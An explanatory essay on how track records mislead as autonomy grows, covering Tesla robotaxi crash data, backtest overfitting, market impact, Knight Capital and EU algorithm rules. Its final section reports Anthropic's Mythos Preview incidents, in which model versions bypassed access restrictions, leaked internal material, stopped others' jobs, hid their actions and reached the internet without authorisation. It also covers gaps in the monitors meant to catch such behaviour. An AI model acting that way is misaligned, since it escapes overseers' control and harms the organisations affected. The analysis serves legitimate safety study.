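Tesla's robotaxis use a modified version of Full Self-Driving (Supervised), the driver-assistance system it sells to car owners. That system steers and brakes while the owner watches and stays ready to take over. The robotaxis first ran with safety monitors in the front seat, and Tesla started removing the monitors on January 22, 2026.

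In July, Tesla's AI chief said that the robotaxis had driven more than 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). The crash reports that Tesla filed with the federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), look worse. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a post on a blog critical of Tesla, counts 43 robotaxi crashes from July 2025 to September 2026, 19 with monitors aboard and 24 driverless. There were three driverless crashes a month from May to July, nine in August and six in September. Both accounts can be true, since "notable" has no fixed meaning and companies have to report minor crashes too.

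The fleet was growing fast, so the monthly crash counts don't show that the cars were getting worse. Motorhead puts the driverless total at nearly 2 million miles through September. If that figure and Tesla's July figure cover the same kind of miles, the cars had roughly 20 reported crashes per million miles up to July and roughly 10 per million afterwards. The counts also don't show that the robotaxis are less safe than human drivers, which is the claim in the post's title. Motorhead mentions one driverless crash that put someone in hospital. By Waymo's benchmark for Austin, where Tesla also runs robotaxis, human drivers would have had six or seven injury crashes over that distance. But there may have been other injuries, and 2 million miles is too few to say much about serious crashes.

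What we'd most like to know is how the crash rate changed when the monitors left, and the published counts can't tell us that. Nineteen crashes with monitors and 24 without would be informative only if we also knew the miles driven in each mode. IIHS points out that federal rules don't require companies to report mileage, and that only Waymo volunteers it in enough detail to calculate driverless crash rates. (California's new rules do ask for it.)

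The Cybercab, the newest model, shows how easily crash counts can mix driverless and supervised driving. *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026) counts eight crashes in the car's first two months of service. Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi* adds that only four of them happened in driverless service, all at about 5 mph or less. The two that caused injuries happened in high-speed tests with a driver in the car.

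People still did some of the driving after the monitors were removed. In five of the crashes that Motorhead counted, a remote operator was driving the car, and in four of those the car had stopped or couldn't continue by itself before the operator took control. Three of the five happened after January 22. Tesla reported its own system as engaged in all five. Motorhead found no crash like this among more than 2,700 reports from Waymo and Zoox, another robotaxi company. Waymo also has remote staff who help its cars when they run into problems. A remote operator can rescue a stuck car but can also cause a crash that the software wouldn't have caused, so a "driverless" car's record may still partly reflect what people did.

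As with Waymo's freeway incidents, some possible failures don't show up as crashes. In October, NHTSA began evaluating a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis break the speed limit in active school zones. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) lists about 1,000 vehicles and no crashes. The petitioner's evidence is three links to videos, and NHTSA hasn't yet decided whether to investigate.

Tesla's far larger record comes from owners using the supervised system. Motorhead reports that Tesla claims nine times fewer major collisions than human drivers. Such a figure measures the software together with an owner who can take over. Estimating how the software would do alone would require simulating what would have happened without the takeovers, as Waymo did. That would be harder with ordinary owners. Waymo trained its safety drivers, restricted their phone use and monitored them for drowsiness, while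 IIHS warns that many drivers trust systems like Tesla's too much and that their attention fades.

The supervised record has also been changing. Motorhead says that city driving grew from 36% to 42% of the system's miles in about a year. Over the first nine months of 2026, airbag crashes in Teslas using driver assistance rose 186% in the city and 160% on highways from a year earlier. Motorhead links the rise to the extra city driving, which is more complex, but the figures don't fit that explanation well. City miles grew about 29% relative to highway miles, while city crashes grew only 10% relative to highway crashes (the periods don't match exactly). Highway driving seems to have contributed at least its share of the rise, most of which may come from more people using the system.

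### Is driver assistance a "false summit"?

In August 2026, Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* argued that it is a mistake to build driverless cars by improving a driver-assist system until it can drive alone. It calls this approach a "false summit" because driving alone brings up "novel situations that humans or simulations might unconsciously smooth over". Electrek's *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla’s self-driving* names the writer as Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's head of AI foundations, and interprets the post as an attack on Tesla, although the post never mentions the company.

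Waymo has an interest in saying this, but the point about evidence holds up. In its 2019 data, people had prevented 14 of the 15 angled collisions.

The post also makes the stronger claim that only a system built for driverless use from the start can reach full autonomy safely. Waymo's record shows that its own approach works on city streets, but it doesn't show that a system built differently would fail. Tesla's cars have now driven nearly 2 million miles without anyone in the front seat to take over, though sometimes with help from a remote driver. Waymo also relied heavily on supervised miles. By 2020 it had driven over 20 million miles on public roads, most of them with a trained person behind the wheel.

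Waymo published the post shortly after its cars had started returning to freeways. The company already had all the driverless experience that the post recommends, but apparently nearly all of it was on city streets. Three months later, its cars were driving into closed lanes again.

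## What happens when a trading strategy gets real money, and then more of it?

A trading firm can give a program more autonomy by giving it more money. Firms usually do this in stages. They first run a backtest, a trial on past market data. Then they let the program trade at live prices with pretend money, then with a little real money, and finally with a lot. The firm uses the record from each stage to decide on the next. But a strategy with enough money changes the prices it trades at, so even a good record can stop applying once the firm responds to it by giving the program more money.

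### Picking the best backtest

Backtests take little effort, so people run many and keep the best. They often compare strategies by the Sharpe ratio, which is the average yearly return above what cash would earn, divided by how much the returns vary. A ratio of 1 is good and 2 is excellent. With $T$ years of data, the measured ratio has a standard error of roughly $1/\sqrt{T}$, or about 0.45 for five years.

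Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, proved that trying fairly few versions of a strategy is enough to get an impressive backtest. If someone tries $N$ independent strategies that are all worthless, the best one will have an expected Sharpe ratio of about

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{T}}\left[(1-\gamma)\,\Phi^{-1}\!\left(1-\frac{1}{N}\right)+\gamma\,\Phi^{-1}\!\left(1-\frac{1}{Ne}\right)\right],$$

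where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function and $\gamma$ is about 0.577. With five years of data, that comes to 0.7 for 10 strategies, 1.0 for 45 and 1.5 for 1,000. The expected ratio on new data is zero in every case.

This can happen without any calculation error. An auditor who reran the winning backtest would get the same 1.0. To see the problem, the auditor would also need to know about the 44 losing strategies, but Bailey and colleagues point out that people rarely report how many they tried.

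In *All that glitters is not gold*, Wiecki, Campbell and colleagues (2016) studied 888 trading algorithms from Quantopian, a website where people wrote and tested them. They ran each algorithm on at least six months of market data from after its author had finished it. The backtest Sharpe ratio explained less than 2.5% of the variation in the later Sharpe ratios (a correlation below 0.16). Quantopian also kept a record of each author's backtests, and the more an author had run, the further the later results fell short of the backtest. A machine-learning model that used many features of each backtest, such as volatility and the largest loss from a peak, explained 17% of the variation in the later ratios.

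Noise in the later results partly explains that weak correlation. Over six months the standard error is about 1.4, which would hide most differences in skill even if the backtests had measured skill perfectly. The link between backtests and the number of attempts is harder to explain by noise. The later results were also still simulated, so the shortfall appeared before any real orders had moved prices.

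Investment banks' strategies show a similar drop once they go live. Suhonen, Lennkh and Perez (2017), summarised in Alpha Architect's *Quantifying Backtest Overfitting in Alternative Beta Strategies* (2018), studied 215 strategies that banks had sold to investors. The median Sharpe ratio fell by 73% between the backtest and live performance, and complex strategies did worse than simple ones.

### Language models and past prices

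A language model may also do well on past data because it has read about what happened. Sury, in *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, describes the paper *Profit Mirage*, in which strategies run by language models made huge returns on historical data, sometimes thousands of percent. The best of them lost at least half of their performance on data from after the models' training cutoff, and many made roughly nothing.

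Researchers can try to keep models from recalling how a stock performed by hiding which company it belongs to. *AI cannot pick stocks* (Klement, 2026) describes a test in which a team at Tsinghua University removed the identifying details of Chinese companies before asking models to trade their shares from the start of 2024 to April 2026. Qwen 3.6 Plus returned 85.3%, against 36.9% for the CSI 300 share index, while Kimi lost 24.2%. Picking Qwen now because it came top would again mean choosing the best of several backtests.

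Testing on live prices solves the leakage problem, because a model's training data can't include news that hasn't happened yet. Several benchmarks from late 2025 run simulated portfolios this way. *LiveTradeBench* (2025) compares 21 models, *AI-Trader* (2025) tests six on US shares, Chinese shares and cryptocurrencies, and *When Agents Trade* (2025) had been running for two months at publication. But because the trades are simulated, researchers have to assume what price each order would have got, and other traders never react to the orders.

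### Small amounts of real money

In its Alpha Arena contest, the American AI lab Nof1 gave six models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrency futures without human intervention. It used real money because it wanted the models to face real fees and real opponents. Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* explains that simulated trading can't reproduce all the difficulties of getting orders filled in a real market. The models could borrow to take positions of up to 20 times their stake. At that limit, a 5% move against a position wipes out the stake.

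Alpha Arena's first season ran for 17 days, from October 18 to November 4, 2025. According to Sina's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026), Qwen3-Max gained 22.3% and DeepSeek v3.1 gained 4.9%. The other four models lost between 30.8% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) and 62.7% (GPT-5).

A week earlier, around October 27, both Qwen and DeepSeek had more than doubled their money. In *Zero alpha*, the blogger magnusross (2025) simulated random trading in the same coins, with similar borrowing and a similar number of trades, and found that it matched the leader's profit about 10% of the time. If six people traded at random and independently, at least one would do that well 47% of the time. An owner who raised the leader's stake on October 27 would have done so just before the market turned, based on a result that luck could easily explain.

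For its second contest, Season 1.5, Nof1 switched to tokens that track US technology shares. Eight models each traded under four sets of rules, with $10,000 for each of the 32 runs. Only six runs made money, and the models had lost about a third of the total capital by early December. Grok 4.20 did best, gaining 34.6% under the rules that let models see their rivals' results, but it gained 12.1% across all four sets of rules.

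Qwen won the first season with only 43 trades, but made 1,418 in one run of the second contest. Sina reports that small changes in the wording of a prompt changed how often models traded, how much they risked and whether they bet on rising or falling prices. So a model's trading record depends on the prompt and the market as well as on the model.

Other contests have had mixed results too. Sina cites a researcher who tracks 11 live contests, in only two of which the median model made money. HKU Business School's *Testing AI in the Real World* (2026) covers a test with larger accounts, in which ten models started with $100,000 each and traded mostly currencies for six weeks. Their results ranged from a gain of 9.9% for Qwen to a loss of 15.1% for DeepSeek. (The announcement says that the models traded in live markets but doesn't say whether the money was real.)

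None of these contests ran long enough to identify a good trader. The standard error of a yearly Sharpe ratio is about 4.6 over 17 days and about 2.9 over six weeks. An excellent strategy, with a true ratio of 2, would need a year to reach two standard errors above zero, and a good one, with a ratio of 1, would need four years. Running more models at once helps less than it seems to, because they all face the same market. Nof1 itself warned that early successes might be luck and that a single run couldn't establish which model was best. Its founder, Jay Azhang, concluded from the two seasons that handing money over completely to language models doesn't work yet. But companies have since replaced the models in those seasons, so the results are weak evidence of what the best current models can do.

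The accounts were also too small to test what happens with more money. In an example trade that Nof1 published, Claude borrowed to hold about $69,000 of bitcoin futures. Billions of dollars of bitcoin futures are traded each day, so an order that small has almost no effect on the price. A model that won every contest of this kind could still lose money with a $100 million account, because its larger orders could move the price against it.

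### Orders that move the price

A fund that wants a lot of shares can't buy them all at the current price. It uses up the cheapest offers, and other traders raise theirs. Traders therefore split a large order into many small ones, but the price still tends to rise as they buy. *Anomalous price impact and the critical nature of liquidity in financial markets* (2011) reports that most studies, across different markets and decades, find roughly the same "square-root" rule for this market impact:

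$$\text{impact} \approx c\,\sigma\sqrt{\frac{Q}{V}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the share's daily volatility, $Q$ is the size of the whole order, $V$ is the usual daily volume and $c$ is a constant near 1. Suppose the volatility is 2%. An order for 0.01% of the daily volume moves the price by about 0.02%, and an order for 1% moves it by about 0.2%. If the strategy's expected gain is 0.2%, the larger order's impact is as big as that gain.

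The actual cost is a bit more complicated, because the rule gives the price change from the first trade to the last. If the price follows the square-root curve as the order fills, the average share costs about two-thirds of that change. But the fund also has to sell, which costs about the same again. For a share that trades $100 million a day, the rule gives:

| Order | Share of daily volume | Price change | Cost of buying and selling | Profit per dollar | Total profit |
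|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 0.01% | 0.02% | 0.03% | 0.17% | $17 |
| $100,000 | 0.1% | 0.06% | 0.08% | 0.12% | $116 |
| $250,000 | 0.25% | 0.10% | 0.13% | 0.07% | $167 |
| $562,500 | 0.56% | 0.15% | 0.20% | 0 | 0 |
| $1,000,000 | 1% | 0.20% | 0.27% | −0.07% | −$667 |

A fund with a long record of $10,000 trades would earn 0.17% on each one. If it raised its orders to $1 million, it would lose money on the same trades, even though its forecasts were just as good. Total profit is highest with orders of $250,000, where costs already take two-thirds of the gain.

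These figures depend heavily on $c$. *Empirical Confirmation of the Square-Root Law of Market Impact* (2026) tested the rule on Apple shares over 178 trading days and found a $c$ of 0.69, or 0.34 after correcting for bias. With 0.34, the fund in the table would break even at nearly 5% of daily volume instead of 0.56%. But the study had to reconstruct the large orders from anonymous trades, so it didn't directly measure any fund's costs.

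The rule is also less reliable for very small orders. *Co-impact* (2018) finds that it holds fairly well between about 0.1% and 10% of daily volume, and the first row of the table is outside that range. *Order flow and price formation* (2021) reports that for orders below about 0.05%, impact is closer to proportional to the order's size, which would make the smallest trades cheaper than the table shows. Above that size, impact doesn't depend on how long the order takes, so the fund can't avoid it by trading more slowly.

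*The "double" square-root law* (2025) suggests that a large order can move the price even if other traders don't guess that the buyer knows something. The researchers took Tokyo Stock Exchange data that identified the traders, shuffled the identities at random, and assembled artificial large orders from unrelated trades. These had the same impact as the real ones. If that's right, a fund with no useful information loses as much to price impact as one with excellent forecasts.

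A fund's costs also depend on who else is trading. According to *Co-impact*, the rule applies to the combined order when several funds trade the same share at once. If four funds each buy 0.25% of the daily volume, the price rises by about 0.2%, twice what each would expect from its own order. A strategy can therefore stop working because other people found it, and its owner's records may not show the problem in advance. AI traders could make this more common if many owners use the same model, and Sina lists herding among the risks that hedge funds worry about.

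### Money that follows a good record

Investors add to the problem by sending money to funds that have done well. Berk and Green (2004), in *Mutual Fund Flows and Performance in Rational Markets*, argue that these inflows remove the advantage the investors were seeking.

Suppose a manager's ideas beat the market index by 5% a year before costs. Each $100 million in the fund adds one percentage point to its annual trading costs, and the manager charges a 1% fee. With $100 million in the fund, investors beat the index by 3%, which attracts more money. At $200 million they still beat it by 2%, so money keeps coming in until the fund reaches $400 million. Trading costs are then 4%, the fee takes the remaining 1%, and investors do no better than they would in an index fund.

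The manager is as skilled as ever and now collects $4 million a year in fees instead of $1 million. A better manager, with ideas worth 9%, would attract $800 million, and that fund's investors would also only match the index. In the model, investors don't know anyone's skill and have to infer it from returns, so each good year raises their estimate and brings in more money. Past returns can therefore be real evidence of skill and still be useless for predicting what a new investor will earn. (The investors as a group would do best if the fund stopped at $200 million, where they gain $4 million a year. But each new investor looks only at their own return.)

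The argument depends on returns falling as a fund grows, and the evidence for that is mixed. *Does Fund Size Erode Mutual Fund Performance?* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2004) found that larger US funds did worse, mainly among funds that bought small companies' shares. That fits with market impact, because those shares trade less. But investors put more money into funds they believe are good, so large and small funds differ in more than size.

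In *How Much Does Size Erode Mutual Fund Performance?*, Reuter and Zitzewitz (2021) avoided this problem by using the star ratings that the research firm Morningstar gives to funds. A fund just above the cut-off for an extra star attracts more money than a nearly identical fund just below it. They found little sign that the extra money reduced later returns. However, their method tests fairly modest increases, and a fund that can take in 10% more money without hurting its returns may not be able to do so with ten times as much.

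*Scale and Skill in Active Management* (Pástor, Stambaugh and Taylor, 2015) compared each fund with itself at different sizes. Returns fell with size, but the effect wasn't statistically significant after a correction for bias. The paper found stronger evidence that funds do worse as the whole industry grows, as one would expect if funds compete for the same trades. *Informative Fund Size, Managerial Skill, and Investor Rationality* (Zhu, 2018) refined the method and did find a significant effect for individual funds. Together, the studies make it likely that size hurts returns, at least in thinly traded shares, but they don't show that it hurts enough to cancel every good manager's advantage.

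### Knight Capital

The losses described so far come from a strategy that works as designed. On August 1, 2012, Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of US share trading, lost over $460 million through a broken program. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) describes what happened in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a case Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

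Knight's order router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. An old feature called Power Peg counted the shares bought or sold so far and stopped sending orders once the customer's order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005, it moved the counting function to another part of the program and didn't retest Power Peg. If activated after that, Power Peg would keep sending orders even when the customer's order was complete. Nobody noticed the problem for seven years because Power Peg was never activated during that time.

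In July 2012, Knight was preparing for the New York Stock Exchange's new programme for small investors' orders. It wrote code to replace Power Peg and reused the flag (a yes-or-no setting on an order) that had once switched Power Peg on. From July 27, it copied the new code to a few servers at a time. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work.

The exchange's programme began on August 1. Seven servers handled the new orders correctly, but on the eighth the flag activated Power Peg. The router sent out millions of orders in response to 212 customer orders, and kept sending them after the customers' orders were complete. Knight traded 397 million shares in about 45 minutes. It was left with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares, and had sold short about $3.15 billion of other shares.

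Its own trading moved prices against it. In 37 stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of the trading volume and the price moved by more than 10%. (In a share with 2% daily volatility, the square-root rule would put the impact of half a day's volume at only 1.4%. Trading on that scale is far outside the range where researchers have found the rule to hold.)

Knight had chances to stop it. Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled", but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. Knight had also set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted positions piled up, but passing the limit didn't stop the orders. Then, while looking for the fault, staff removed the new code from the seven servers that were working, which caused the flag to activate Power Peg on those as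 well.

In terms of the formula at the start, Power Peg was almost certain to err in a situation that had never come up. Its clean record since 2005 was accurate but gave no evidence of what it would do if something switched it on. The gradual rollout didn't provide that evidence either. Installing the new code on a few servers a day was cautious, but the orders that would use it didn't arrive until August 1, so the earlier stages couldn't show how any server would handle them.

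A US rule already required brokers to have automatic limits that block erroneous orders, and Knight's compliance department had concluded that its controls met the rule. In its review, Knight had mostly checked that existing controls worked as intended, and hadn't considered what would happen if the router itself malfunctioned. Knight had also lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011 after a system used leftover test data to quote prices. According to the SEC, Knight fixed that problem without considering whether other systems could send erroneous orders too.

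### The EU's limits on new algorithms

European rules now deal with deployment directly. European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2016), which has the number 2017/589, covers investment firms that trade by algorithm. Article 7 requires them to test their algorithms in an environment separate from the one where they really trade. Under Article 8, before a firm deploys an algorithm, it must set limits on:

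- how many financial instruments the algorithm trades
- the price, value and number of its orders
- the size of its positions
- how many trading venues it sends orders to

According to the regulation's preamble, firms should control deployment in this way even if the algorithm has already been successful on another trading venue, and should also monitor it more closely. Starting small again is sensible because an order that is tiny on one exchange may be large enough to move prices on another.

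Other articles address failures like Knight's more directly. Firms must be able to cancel all their unexecuted orders immediately. They must also cap how many times a strategy can repeat itself, and once a strategy reaches the cap, the system has to switch off until a designated staff member turns it back on. A working cap could have stopped Power Peg early, whereas limits on the new code alone might not have, because the orders came from the old code. Every year, firms also have to test their systems with twice the highest volume of trades and messages from the previous six months, though a firm that plans to grow tenfold would need to go well beyond that.

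How well this works depends on the firms and their supervisors. ESMA (2026), the EU's financial markets regulator, published a briefing in February because national authorities differed in how they supervised algorithmic trading, including testing and order controls. The law firm Macfarlanes notes that the briefing isn't binding, but that ESMA expects firms to consider in their annual self-assessments how AI influences their algorithms. Article 8 lets each firm decide the size of its limits and doesn't specify what the firm must learn from trading under them before raising them.

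## What has happened as AI agents were given more access and less supervision?

AI developers also start with a small group of users. Anthropic gives a new model to its own staff before releasing it to anyone else, and counts trouble-free use as evidence that the model is safe. But staff who find a model reliable tend to give it harder work and watch it less. That happened with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released to a limited group of customers in April 2026.

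### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview, its published report on the model's abilities and test results, describes the model as more reliable than any before it. Staff therefore used it widely, often with more access and less frequent human contact than they had given earlier models. It failed rarely, but its failures tended to have worse consequences than those of less capable models.

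Most of the serious incidents happened because the model took extreme measures to finish a difficult task. Early versions got around access restrictions and posted internal material on public websites without being asked. When a researcher asked one version to stop a single test job, it stopped everyone's similar jobs, despite warnings to be careful. In a few cases the model also hid what it had done. After investigating, Anthropic was fairly confident that the model had been trying to do its assigned task by unacceptable means and had no hidden goal.

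Anthropic counted a few dozen significant incidents. Nearly all of them, including all of the most severe, involved versions that came before some of its most effective training against such behaviour. It hasn't seen the final version do anything as bad, though that version still takes reckless shortcuts when less is at stake. The incidents therefore aren't a fair record of the model that customers received. But Anthropic presumably had less time to watch the final version, so that version's record is shorter. Waymo's record has the same problem because its software changes too.

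These behaviours were rare. Anthropic's automated monitoring flagged attempts to get around restrictions in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of the model's responses, and clear dishonesty in fewer than 1 in 500,000. Anthropic warns that cover-ups could be more frequent in other kinds of work, for example where the opportunity for one is more obvious.

### The mountain guide

Anthropic called Mythos Preview its best-aligned model to date "by a significant margin", meaning roughly that it behaved as Anthropic intended more consistently than earlier models did. But Anthropic also thought the model probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any it had released.

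Anthropic compares the model to a seasoned mountain guide to explain how it can be more careful and still pose more risk. The guide is more careful than a novice, but gets hired for harder climbs and can take clients to more dangerous and remote places. These added dangers can outweigh the guide's care.

Some invented numbers show how this works for a company that replaces an old model with a new one:

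| | Hard tasks a month | Reckless actions per 1,000 tasks | Average damage | Damage a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model, old work | 1,000 | 1 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| New model, old work | 1,000 | 0.5 | $2,000 | $1,000 |
| New model, new work | 10,000 | 0.5 | $5,000 | $25,000 |

The new model is reckless half as often but does twice as much damage each time because it is more capable, so the total damage on the old work is the same. The company then gives it ten times as many hard tasks and access to more important systems, and the total damage rises 25-fold. The new model would still do better in every row on a test that measured only how often each model was reckless.

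Anthropic also says that oversight may weaken as models become more capable, because a more capable model often solves problems in ways that the average user finds less intuitive. This makes its work harder to check casually, and people are also tempted to check it less because the model is useful.

A seasoned guide has usually worked up to the hardest climbs over many years and has a record on climbs nearly as hard. Staff gave Mythos Preview wider access after a much shorter time, so the comparison is a little generous in this respect.

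### What the tests missed

Anthropic didn't know how risky the early versions were when it first gave them to staff. As a new precaution, it kept the first usable version out of its internal agent tools for 24 hours while only a small group tested it. Staff ran about a dozen kinds of assessment, found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals (a consistent pursuit of something its developers don't want), and recommended going ahead. The worst behaviour appeared only later, during monitored internal use.

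The behaviour was hard to detect in testing partly because it is rare. Even if test responses went wrong as often as ordinary ones, testers would need about 30,000 responses to have a 95% chance of seeing something that happens once in 10,000, and 1.5 million for something that happens once in 500,000. Anthropic's main automated audit puts each model through 2,300 sessions. Each session can include dozens of conversations, and many of the scenarios are designed to provoke bad behaviour, so the audit is more likely to catch rare behaviour than those figures suggest. But the automated auditor has difficulty imitating long sessions on networked computers, where the behaviour occurred.

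In a later review, Anthropic also said that limiting access to a few people conflicted with testing the model in as many settings as it would meet in real use. One assessment was meant to get around this by replaying a week of real prompts that staff had given to coding agents. If staff wrote those prompts for earlier models, the replay would have contained little of the harder work they later gave Mythos Preview.

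### The continuity argument

Anthropic also relies on the records of older models. In Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which accompanied the system card, the company uses what it calls a continuity argument:

1. Earlier models, up to and including Claude Opus 4.6, weren't good enough at deception to hide a dangerous goal reliably across a huge amount of use.
2. If one of them had consistently pursued such a goal, people would have seen warning signs.
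3. Nobody saw any after Anthropic released those models.
4. Anthropic's way of developing models therefore tends to produce ones without such goals, and a new model with broadly similar traits probably has none either.

Two months earlier, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for February had rated the risk of sabotage by its models as "very low but not negligible". Opus 4.6 was the main model under review, and according to Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026), much of the company's confidence in it rested on this argument from continuity.

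Anthropic gave the argument less weight for Mythos Preview because the jump in capability from Opus 4.6 was larger than the jump between earlier releases. Opus 4.6's good behaviour is informative partly because the model was bad at hiding things. The more capable a new model is than Opus 4.6, the less we can assume that it shares the older model's traits, and the weaker the evidence from its own good behaviour. The next section discusses the possibility that a model might behave well only because it can't yet get away with behaving badly. Anthropic still thought the argument provided some evidence, because the parts of model development that matter most for alignment had changed less. It rated the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models".

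Anthropic also notes that someone might have corrupted the training data of one model in the series, in which case the others' good behaviour would be weak evidence about that one. When it deliberately tried to produce misaligned models, it found that small changes to its normal training didn't readily make a model coherently or subtly misaligned. But it cautions that those experiments used models from the Claude Sonnet 4 generation, which are much less capable than Mythos Preview.

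The argument also covers only models with dangerous goals. The incidents with Mythos Preview don't refute it, because they were mostly reckless ways of doing assigned work. That recklessness carried over from the older model. Anthropic notes that Opus 4.6 also sometimes took concerning actions to get around obstacles. The older model's record therefore did contain a warning, but the behaviour had done less harm in that less capable model.

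The argument also doesn't deal with changes in access. Anthropic writes that it would consider serious harm very unlikely if models couldn't reliably do complex technical work and people reviewed everything closely, and more likely if models routinely did such work with very little oversight. Mythos Preview was more capable and worked more autonomously than any earlier Claude model. Even if it had exactly the same motives as Opus 4.6, the older model's record would come from safer conditions.

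### Weeks without a major incident

In March, METR, which tests AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's case for Opus 4.6 (*Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, 2026). METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low but not negligible. It said it would have been less confident if the model hadn't already been in public use for weeks without major incidents or dramatic new displays of capability.

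In its continuity argument, Anthropic used one model's record as evidence about the next, while METR counted public use of the same model it was assessing. METR put less trust in inferences from one model to the next because it thought the changes in scale and training between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 might be too large for the older model's behaviour to give strong assurance about the newer one.

A few weeks of public use cover far more situations than any test. People would probably notice a catastrophe, but they are much less likely to notice subtle sabotage of research, one of the risks under review. METR also pointed out some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's alignment assessment had missed, and suspected there was more.

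METR's agreement came with a condition about who was using the model. Anthropic had listed several assumptions that had to hold for its conclusions to apply to later models. METR wanted it to add that no other major AI developer uses Claude at a scale and with safeguards that would give Claude more opportunity for sabotage than it has at Anthropic. If another developer did, part of the case would be substantially weaker, even with the same model.

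### Why Anthropic raised its estimate

In August 2026, Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents (Axios, *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026).

In four cases, Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests of how well they could attack computer systems. Anthropic had deliberately run the models without their usual cyber safeguards. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic disclosed three of the cases on July 30 and found the fourth in August.

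The UK AI Security Institute reported a separate incident on August 4. It had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5, a later model, internet access for a cyber test, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions online. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents partly to the company's own operational security, and also to two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

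The apparent rate of such incidents depends on which sessions are counted. Anthropic found the first three by searching about 141,000 records of test sessions in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, a rate of roughly one in 47,000. It later searched about 481 million records of many kinds and found the same four incidents and nothing else as bad, a rate of about one in 120 million. The larger search is good evidence that Anthropic hadn't overlooked many similar cases. But the rate from the first search is more relevant to an owner deciding whether to give a model both a hacking task and an internet connection, because most of the 481 million records presumably come from sessions that had neither.

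The fourth incident happened in January 2026 and involved an early version of Opus 4.6. Neither Anthropic's February report nor METR's March review could include it, because nobody had found it yet. It fits METR's suspicion that Opus 4.6 had misbehaved without being detected, and it doesn't contradict METR's statement, which was about public use. Part of the old record was therefore incomplete even for the period it covered.

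The January incident went unnoticed in the logs for about seven months, which weakens the second step of the continuity argument, that people would have seen warning signs. The blogger thezvi makes a similar objection in *Anthropic Risk Report*, noting that Anthropic found the internet access only in a retrospective review prompted by events at OpenAI. Anthropic could reply that a model consistently pursuing a dangerous goal would leave many signs instead of four. The larger search supports that reply, but it holds only if someone looks where those signs would appear.

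Routine monitoring also has gaps. In thezvi's account of the August report, one of Anthropic's monitors covers a 25% sample of the potentially risky actions taken through its most common coding tools. A second stage filters out false alarms, and researchers read around 50 of the remaining cases a week. The filter cuts false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two of Anthropic's tests it removed most of the real problems too.

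Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August still uses experience with earlier models, now as one of four reasons for thinking that severe, widespread and undetected misalignment is very unlikely. It lists as a limitation that capabilities and behaviour might change suddenly with scale. According to the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic thought its arguments probably still justified a rating below "low", but raised the rating because it had become less certain. The new rating therefore doesn't reflect a measured increase in risk. thezvi would lean towards "medium", and doubts that these labels have strict definitions.

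METR staff also reviewed this part of the August report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could examine its reasoning but couldn't check the logs themselves.

Anthropic continues to count internal use as evidence. In the system card for Mythos 5.1, it calls its assessment of that model somewhat weaker than the one for Mythos 5, because staff had used the newer model less. The August report also covers Model 2, a somewhat more capable model than Mythos 5 that Anthropic doesn't plan to release. According to thezvi, Anthropic first gave it to staff only in places with better controls. A record from those places will be better evidence about the controls than about what the model would do without them.

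### Exposure, capability or behaviour?

When failures get worse after an agent gains autonomy, there are three possible explanations. The agent may have more chances to do harm, or fewer people who would stop it. It may be more capable, so that its mistakes succeed more often or do more damage. Or its behaviour may have changed, so that it now chooses actions it wouldn't have chosen before in the same situation.

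Anthropic attributes the extra risk from Mythos Preview to the model's capabilities and the new uses they make possible. All the versions Anthropic used looked safer than Opus 4.6 in every test that isolated the model's decisions. Some measures improved greatly, with behaviour related to deception falling by more than half.

The evidence for greater capability is strong. Mythos Preview was the first leading model to complete a simulated attack on a corporate network that would take an expert an estimated 10 hours or more. During training, it tried to get past network restrictions in about 0.05% of episodes and succeeded in about 0.01%, or roughly one attempt in five. A weaker model that tried equally often would presumably have succeeded less often, and its developers might have worried less about the attempts.

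The claim that behaviour didn't get worse is harder to establish. It rests largely on the same tests that failed to reveal the severe incidents. Those tests compare the two models fairly in the settings they cover, but they are weaker evidence about long sessions on networked computers. To find out whether Opus 4.6 would have behaved better there, Anthropic would need to give it the same work and access, with equally little supervision. Anthropic has moved toward this by adding scenarios that continue real sessions in which Opus 4.6 or an early version of Mythos Preview behaved recklessly.

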